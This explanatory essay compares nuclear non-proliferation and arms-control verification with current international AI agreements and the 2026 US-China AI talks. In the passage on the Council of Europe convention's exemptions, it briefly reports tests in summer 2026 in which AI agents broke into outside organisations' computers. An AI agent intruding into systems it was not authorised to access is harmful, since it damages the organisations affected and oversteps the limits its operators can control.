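The NPT took effect in 1970. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Other members promise not to build any, and open their nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they can expect help with civilian nuclear technology. More than 190 countries have joined. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington,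 none has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. At least five members pursued secret nuclear work:

| Member | What exposed the secret work | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | The Gulf War of 1991 | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea | IAEA measurements in 1992 | It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iran | An exile group in 2002, then IAEA inspections | Sanctions, a deal in 2015, air strikes in 2025 and 2026 |
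| Libya | Western intelligence and an intercepted cargo in 2003 | It gave up the programme that year |
| Syria | Foreign intelligence, by 2007 | Israel bombed the reactor |

Iraq exploited early inspections in which the IAEA checked only the sites and materials that a country declared. It passed those checks while building uranium enrichment equipment at undeclared sites. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a weapon design and about 36 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Most of this uranium was research reactor fuel that the agency already knew about, but Iraq had planned to divert it. CSIS cites experts who think Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test.

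The IAEA then began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. An Additional Protocol, approved in 1997, gave inspectors wider access, and 133 countries had adopted it by early 2021. Syria had not adopted it, and the agency largely missed its reactor at Al-Kibar.

In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had extracted plutonium, a bomb material, more often than it admitted. The United States considered bombing the Yongbyon reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul, and Washington negotiated a freeze instead. The freeze collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the following January, as any member may do with three months' notice, and carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 despite UN sanctions. Cheating was likely to be detected but unlikely to bring a decisive response, so the chance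 of both was too small to deter a government that thought its survival was at stake.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a supplier to Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs home and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. Pakistan did not violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it had never joined. Khan's network then sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using a factory in Malaysia and trading companies in Dubai, much as chip smugglers use intermediaries in third countries.

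In October 2003 Western authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist at the centre of the supply network, confessed on television a few months later, and Pakistan's president pardoned him at once. Khan faced little legal penalty because his home state protected him.

In 2004 the Security Council then adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state, including those outside the NPT, to outlaw this kind of trade and control exports. But the resolution could not recover designs that had already leaked. Swiss investigators found digital copies of weapon designs on network members' computers, and nobody can be sure who else has them. A buyer with the designs still needed thousands of precisely made centrifuges and years of work, so governments could stop Libya's programme even after the leak.

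### Iran and the use of force

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. After its enrichment plant at Natanz was exposed in 2002, years of sanctions led to the 2015 deal, under which Iran accepted close inspection and agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Iran later enriched to 60%, close to the 90% normally used in weapons. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at that level, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

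On June 12, 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. A second war began on February 28, 2026, and brought more strikes on nuclear sites.

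Bombing Iran's nuclear sites destroyed equipment that two decades of diplomacy had failed to remove, but it also left inspectors with very little information. Iran has not said what became of its enriched uranium, and by November 2026 the IAEA had not had access to the bombed sites for almost a year and a half. In the previous quarter, its inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

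Inspections had seemed about to resume in June, after the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). But in September Iran called it "irrational" to expect normal inspections under continuing attack, according to state broadcaster PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month. By November 23 the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee was saying members were ready to pass an urgent law to leave the NPT, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026).

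It is too early to say whether the bombing prevented an Iranian weapon or made one more likely. An attack raises S in the deterrence inequality, but it can also raise B, because a government that has just been bombed has more reason to want a deterrent. Earlier strikes had different outcomes. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq built the larger secret programme that inspectors uncovered ten years later. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its bombed reactor at Al-Kibar.

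### Weapons that nobody built

The NPT has worked better than a list of its violators suggests. In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them in the 1970s. Today nine countries do. Of the five that have acquired them since, China tested its first bomb before the treaty existed; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined; and North Korea left. Dozens of other countries have the money and skill to build a bomb but have not done so.

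Sweden and Switzerland explored building nuclear weapons but gave up the idea. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure in the 1970s and 1980s, because both depended on the United States for their defence. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Not all of these governments were committed to restraint from the start, but outside powers had enough leverage over some of them to make the weapons not worth pursuing or keeping.

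It is hard to establish how much of this the treaty caused. Sceptics say that the countries that join are those that don't want the bomb, so membership correlates with restraint but doesn't cause it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

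The most careful study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with non-members that had seemed about as likely to join. It estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance per year of pursuing nuclear weapons, against 1.14% for a member. If each year were independent, the chance over ten years would be about 50% for the non-member and 11% for the member. But governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so no researcher can be sure that the matched countries wanted the bomb equally. CSIS calls the result strong evidence but thinks the question of the treaty's effect may never have a definite answer.

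Researchers have the same dispute about other treaties. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) accepts that selection bias is a "very real problem" but argues that treaties constrain governments even after researchers allow for it.

### A review of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in PNAS in 2022 by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, is the broadest review so far of treaties' effects. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*.

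The review found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their goals. It found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Some seemed to do harm. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences afterwards.

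Outside trade and finance, the review found that enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design features associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference, according to Poirier and Hoffman in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to achieve less, perhaps because more governments had to agree to the text.

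The finding supports those who say that a treaty without penalties constrains only states that already want to comply, but it has weaknesses. Enforcement mechanisms aren't assigned to treaties at random, and governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The penalties would then look effective even if they did little. "No measurable benefit" also covers treaties that nobody has studied well, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge.

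Another problem is that the team compared these different studies by converting each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A tiny effect in a huge dataset can produce a higher Z than a large effect in a small one, so the comparison shows how confidently researchers have detected effects but is a poor guide to their size. Arms treaties are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they involve few states and rare events.

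The nuclear record also complicates the result on transparency. The NPT has no penalties of its own, but other states have used IAEA findings to help decide when to impose sanctions or threaten force. Comparing the mechanisms written into treaties can miss enforcement from outside them.

### High compliance and shallow treaties

States obey most of the treaties they sign, usually without the threat of punishment. Some legal scholars concluded that enforcement matters little, and that breaches mostly come from unclear wording or a lack of administrative capacity. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to sign. They compared judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before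 because it has switched to easier music.

They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. A deeper treaty usually gives each side more to gain by cheating, so it needs a bigger penalty. They illustrate this with two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without an agreement. If the only punishment is to suspend the deal, a suspension of two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut in tariffs, but even permanent suspension can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. Larger cuts would make both countries better off, but neither could trust the other to keep to them.

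The record of Cold War arms treaties is fairly consistent with the argument that treaties struggle to constrain determined states. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze missile launchers at roughly the numbers the two sides already had or were building. The second, in 1979, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. Compliance with limits this loose is weak evidence of how states would treat stricter ones.

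The treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain. The United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of missiles and agreed to cut strategic warheads by about 40%, though the treaties set no formal penalties for violations. Downs and colleagues suggest that these treaties were shallower than they look because the Soviet system was changing and the country no longer wanted the weapons. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any deep treaty that held can be explained away by saying that its members' interests had changed.

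They find better support in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of the main naval powers. They consider it the most ambitious arms agreement of its kind. Several members cheated. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one were each 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded a 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little about those it knew of.

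### Why states refuse inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states usually refuse inspections that could reveal cheating because inspectors who can see a forbidden weapon can see other things too. Inspectors who check a base for missiles, for example, also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. Ignoring the discounting of future payoffs, the first state keeps the agreement if

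[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, τ is the chance that the other state detects it, G is the gain from having the weapon and k is the cost of the work. S is what the cheat loses when the deal collapses, so it plays the same part as the penalty in the deterrence inequality. The term in square brackets is the chance that the cheating comes out, either because the weapon appears or because the other state detects the work first.

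With made-up values of G = 100, S = 20 and k = 2, the watching state needs a τ of at least 33% if λ is 10%, and at least 87.5% if λ is 20%. Doubling the speed at which a cheat can succeed therefore requires much closer monitoring.

The inspected state also has a limit on how much openness it can accept. Above that limit, it reveals so much that the other side would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If the limit is 50%, an agreement is possible in the slower case but not in the faster one. Coe and Vaynman show that without this security problem, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting the weapon.

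Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because, they argue, Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow him. Washington read the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. In November 2026 Iran made a similar complaint, citing security concerns and an American reward offer for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). A government with something to hide would make the same complaint, so outsiders can't tell from a refusal whether a government is hiding anything.

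The theory also explains why the successful naval limits between the world wars covered battleships, which spies could watch under construction, while talks on armies and air forces failed. Outsiders could count large ships fairly well but found it much harder to tell whether a ship was 20% too heavy, and Japanese violations went undetected. Most Cold War agreements similarly limited things that satellites could see. States accepted inspectors in the rarer cases where a visit would reveal little beyond whether they were complying. War on the Rocks points out that states have managed arms control when relations were tense as well as when they were good.

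### What carries over to AI

A biological weapons laboratory uses ordinary equipment and can look like any vaccine plant, but training a frontier AI model takes chips from a handful of suppliers. Suppliers of nuclear equipment are also few enough to coordinate, and they have done so since India tested a bomb in 1974. Chip suppliers could in principle do the same and report their sales to an inspectorate.

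Coe and Vaynman think a ban on producing bomb-grade material is easier to monitor than a ban on turning it into bombs, because enrichment plants and reactors are large, few and slow, whereas assembling a weapon is quick and can pass for conventional explosives work. The largest data centres are also visible, so by the same reasoning governments should find it easier to monitor large clusters of chips than the research and smaller training runs that improve a model afterwards. How well they could do either depends on technical verification methods that are still being developed.

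Other lessons from the nuclear case don't transfer to AI. Nuclear weapons have no commercial market, and most countries could forgo them without giving up much income. AI models earn large revenues, and the same model may write software for a bank and help plan a military operation. A limit on frontier AI would thus be deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, and would need correspondingly strong penalties. The NPT also restricted the strongest states least, since it let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. A limit on the most capable models would restrict the leading countries most, and any enforcement would rely on those same countries.

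Unlike uranium, model weights can also be copied. Iran's missing uranium amounts to 440 kilograms, and every kilogram that inspectors find is one that nobody else holds. Model weights are more like Khan's drawings, except that a buyer of the drawings still needed years of work, while a buyer of weights needs only enough chips to run them. Inspectors who find one copy still don't know how many others exist. Controls on compute are therefore much better at delaying the creation of a dangerous model than at containing it afterwards.

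Inspectors would also have trouble distinguishing civilian from military work. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a violation depends on purpose, which is hard to see. AI poses the same difficulty because identical chips in identical buildings can serve either use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when outsiders can't easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is part of both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors then have to look closely, which for AI could expose company secrets, model weights and military projects running on the same machines.

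Better technology may not resolve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes that small satellites and AI can make monitoring cheaper and more thorough, but the same information can give the monitoring state a military advantage. The speed of AI progress makes the problem worse. Iraq, North Korea and Iran each spent many years on their programmes, which gave other governments time to notice, argue and respond, whereas AI capabilities can change a great deal within a year. In Coe and Vaynman's model, faster progress for a cheat means a higher λ, so an AI agreement would probably need closer inspection than any nuclear treaty has achieved, in places where states and companies have more to hide.

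## International AI agreements already in force or signed

Governments have opened only one binding multilateral treaty on AI for signature, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, and it has not yet taken effect. The other main agreements are voluntary. None of them has inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and none sets a penalty for breaking it.

| Agreement | Legal status | Who checks compliance | Notable absentees |
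|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding once in force | Governments report on themselves | China, Russia, India |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Voluntary | No official body | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | Voluntary | No official body | United States, United Kingdom |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Creates no duties | No duties to check | United States (voted against the panel's members) |
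| A Coruña declaration on military AI (2026) | Voluntary | No official body | United States, China |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. One of its committees adopted a preparatory paper on AI law in December 2021, and its ministers approved the AI treaty in May 2024. Eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, joined the negotiations, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024). The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on September 5, 2024.

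The Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) requires each government that joins to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI systems consistent with human rights and stop people from using them to undermine democratic institutions. The measures must cover transparency, accountability, discrimination and privacy. When an AI system significantly affects someone's rights, that person must be able to get enough information to contest the decision and must have an authority to complain to. Governments must also assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to ban particular uses.

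The convention's words "adopt or maintain" give governments wide discretion. The drafters explained that a government may rely on laws it already has, that non-binding guidance can count as a measure, and that the convention creates no new human rights obligations. A country with decent privacy and discrimination law could probably ratify it without changing much, which makes it a shallow treaty in Downs and colleagues' terms. High compliance would therefore be weak evidence that it constrains anyone.

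Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other companies, a government can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures" (European Commission, 2025). The EU has declared that it will apply the duties to companies through its AI Act. Norway will also apply them, while Ukraine chose other measures. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly wanted every member to apply the convention fully to companies, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

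### What the convention exempts

The convention does not cover national defence. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

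These exemptions cover most of the projects that people fear in a race to superintelligence. The defence exemption applies to a frontier model trained by an army, and the research exemption probably applies to one that a company trains and keeps in the laboratory. A government could argue that the convention covers tests like those of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers, but it would then have to take only the measures it considered appropriate. The parliamentary assembly had asked for a narrower security exemption. The AI Act, the EU's main law for carrying out the convention, has a similar exemption, according to EU Monitor.

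Government representatives will monitor the convention through a Conference of the Parties. Each government must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can interpret the text, make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot inspect laboratories or impose fines. Each party must also give an independent domestic body the power to oversee compliance. This oversight could matter in a country with strong courts and regulators, but much less where the government controls them. A party can leave the convention with little more than three months' notice, much as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

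### One ratification out of five

The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. On October 23, 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register listed 21 signatories and one ratification (Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU ratified on May 15, 2026, after the European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

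The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three of the next four ratifications must come from countries that belong to the Council. No EU country has signed separately, so unless more countries sign, there are 15 candidates, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Ukraine and San Marino. Switzerland has decided to ratify but needs new legislation first, and it will not start consulting on a draft until spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by OFCOM, the Swiss communications office.

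The United States signed the treaty under President Biden. Ratification would normally need two thirds of the Senate, and the Trump administration has not pursued it. China did not take part in the negotiations. Six of the eleven outside states that took part have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies made promises that go further on paper than the convention. Four more had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it measures and manages severe risks, before the Paris summit that month. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below them, it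 promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This covers training as well as release and applies directly to companies. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by March 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Of the other eight, Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had not published one, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI on its devices. Nobody punished these eight companies, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight broken promises that November. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*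 (2025) listed the same twelve companies in December.

The published frameworks are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. So although it may be unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power, much of the shortfall is not due to the difficulty of the science.

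Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that several measure risk relative to their competitors. Once one developer releases a dangerous model, companies that measure risk this way can relax their own standards without breaking their commitments. Their promise to stop lasts only as long as their competitors hold back, as in the assurance game.

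These scores measure what companies wrote down, and outsiders know much less about what the companies do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and that Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had promised to pay for outside reviews. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By the following April, three of them had not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). By the end of 2024, however, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

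### Summit declarations and the United Nations

The Bletchley Park summit also produced a declaration by 28 countries and the EU. The United States and China both signed it, which has rarely happened since. China did not sign the Seoul Declaration but signed the next summit's statement, in Paris, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records. About 60 countries joined that statement in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and dealt too little with national security.

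At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone obtain biological weapons, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit (Freshfields). The Paris statement contained no thresholds. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, along with more than 80 other governments and organisations. That declaration is voluntary and mostly concerns access to AI and its economic benefits, so endorsing it committed them to little.

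In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which is to publish a yearly assessment of AI, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, and neither can make rules. The United States still opposed them. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert control over AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

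A panel without powers can still influence states' decisions. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states that fear a catastrophe enough will pause without any enforcement, so an assessment that both Washington and Beijing believed could do more to bring about a pause than a weak rule. American opposition makes that shared belief less likely.

### Autonomous weapons and military AI

Since 2014, diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2019 they agreed on 11 nonbinding guiding principles. Their latest mandate gave a group of experts until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to draw up elements of a possible instrument, a step that comes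 before negotiating one.

Most governments want faster negotiations. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks in New York, where no country has a veto. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and a year later the United States also opposed a similar resolution. The majority could write a treaty without these four countries, but it would mainly bind countries that are not leading the technology.

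Voluntary declarations on military AI have lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China declined. The two governments have preferred to deal with each other directly, as Presidents Trump and Xi did later in 2026.

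The diplomats have a harder problem than the negotiators of the 1922 naval treaty, who could count battleships. Software determines whether a drone waits for a human decision before it fires, and the drone's owner can change that software after an inspection. A government that gave up weapons that fire without a human decision would have little way of knowing whether its rivals had done the same.

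### How long agreements take

The committee published its preparatory paper in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even if four more signatories ratified the convention in December 2026, it would not take effect until April 1, 2027, more than five years after that paper. The negotiators were finishing their text in March 2024. Over the next two years, the software tasks that Anthropic's best model could complete became 180 times as long, and at the end of that period the convention still had no ratifications.

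Other treaties give some idea of whether this is slow. The last column applies Anthropic's four-month doubling time for task length to the wait between signature and entry into force:

| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Wait | Growth in task length over such a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | October 1963 | 2 months | 1.4 times |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | March 1970 | 20 months | 32 times |
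| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | November 2001 | July 2004 | 31 months | about 215 times |
| AI convention | September 2024 | April 2027 at the earliest | 31 months | about 215 times |

The AI convention is not late by the Council of Europe's standards. The Budapest Convention is also a Council of Europe treaty, and the organisation's 1981 data protection convention took more than four and a half years to enter into force. The test ban shows that governments can move much faster. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had talked about nuclear testing since 1958, but once their leaders wanted a partial ban, they negotiated it in under two weeks, and the US Senate approved it within two months. Leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify, made agreement easier.

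How much delay matters depends on the rule. A limit on training compute becomes outdated quickly as training methods improve, while a right to contest automated decisions lasts longer because it applies to weak and strong models alike. The AI convention would be a poor model for a compute limit because its amendments take effect only after every party has accepted them. Companies can revise their own policies far more easily. Anthropic has issued eight versions of its safety framework since the convention opened for signature, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Companies can also weaken their rules whenever they become inconvenient.

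### The case for soft agreements

Defenders of voluntary agreements see them as a start. The Seoul commitments came only six months after Bletchley and included Chinese companies, which a binding agreement on the same terms probably would not have done. The summits have also given officials and scientists regular contact across borders, which would help if governments later wanted to negotiate a treaty quickly.

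Shared definitions can also save time. The Council of Europe's negotiators took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that had revised its non-binding principles in November 2023. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same wording. For frontier AI, though, negotiators would need to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous and how to measure them, which governments failed to do after the Seoul summit.

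Voluntary norms have also begun to turn into law. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to give the AI Office a safety framework. Mistral had published none under the Seoul commitments, but it signed the code and must now supply one. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. Many leading developers have their headquarters in California, so the state can easily take them to court.

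A $1 million fine is less than 0.1% of the cost of the $1.55 billion training run in the earlier example, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Because companies can be fined for breaking the commitments in their frameworks, the law may also encourage them to promise less.

Privacy law also moved from voluntary guidelines to enforceable rules, over 38 years. The OECD issued voluntary guidelines in 1980, the Council of Europe's convention followed in 1981, the EU passed a directive in 1995, and the GDPR introduced large fines in 2018. European regulators still can't collect their fines from Clearview. Voluntary norms seem to become binding where lawmakers already want them to, which helps constrain reluctant domestic companies much more than determined foreign ones.

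### Changes in conduct

The Seoul commitments probably led companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, but the other nine companies published theirs afterwards. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI did so within days of the February 2025 deadline. The EU was drafting its AI code of practice at the same time, which may have given some of them another reason to publish.

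It is much harder to show that the commitments changed what companies build or release. Anthropic has kept its Mythos models off general sale, the kind of restraint the signatories promised. But Anthropic first published its safety framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so it might well have held the models back without the summit.

Governments also changed their conduct, at least for a while. The United States and Britain announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, as CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* recounts, and governments there backed an international scientific report on AI risks, which has since appeared regularly. Both institutes still test models. In 2025, however, Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its duties included guarding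 against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

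## The US-China talks on superintelligence in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the leading AI models, began to talk about the dangers of those models. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two countries set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but they still have not agreed to any limit on what their companies may build.

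The American name for these talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the US government would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, in all its documents, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The dialogue therefore covers AI in general, including today's models.

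### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The delegations were poorly matched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, then at the White House and now at Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

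Later that year, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The Geneva talks lapsed when Trump took office. An outgoing official had urged the new administration to continue them but found it uninterested, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The administration changed its mind in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump flew to Beijing in May.

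At that summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI governance (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The first session took place four months later. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, held in the United States shortly before Xi's visit (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations. Negotiating AI safety alongside tariffs and farm exports gives each government more to bargain with, but a trade dispute could then interrupt the safety talks.

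Bessent was an unlikely peacemaker, because he had threatened in July to sanction Chinese laboratories over distillation and had warned in early September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

### The September agreement

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. On the second day, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But Xi used the visit to urge safeguards that would keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump may still have been right about China's position on the pace of development, since Al Jazeera reports that both leaders had rebuffed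 calls from the American technology industry to slow down.

The White House announced the results late on September 25 in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own list the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session by or in November.

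The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference in wording matters little in itself, but it was an early case of Washington announcing an agreement that Beijing did not repeat.

Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. The two militaries agreed to speed up separate work on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

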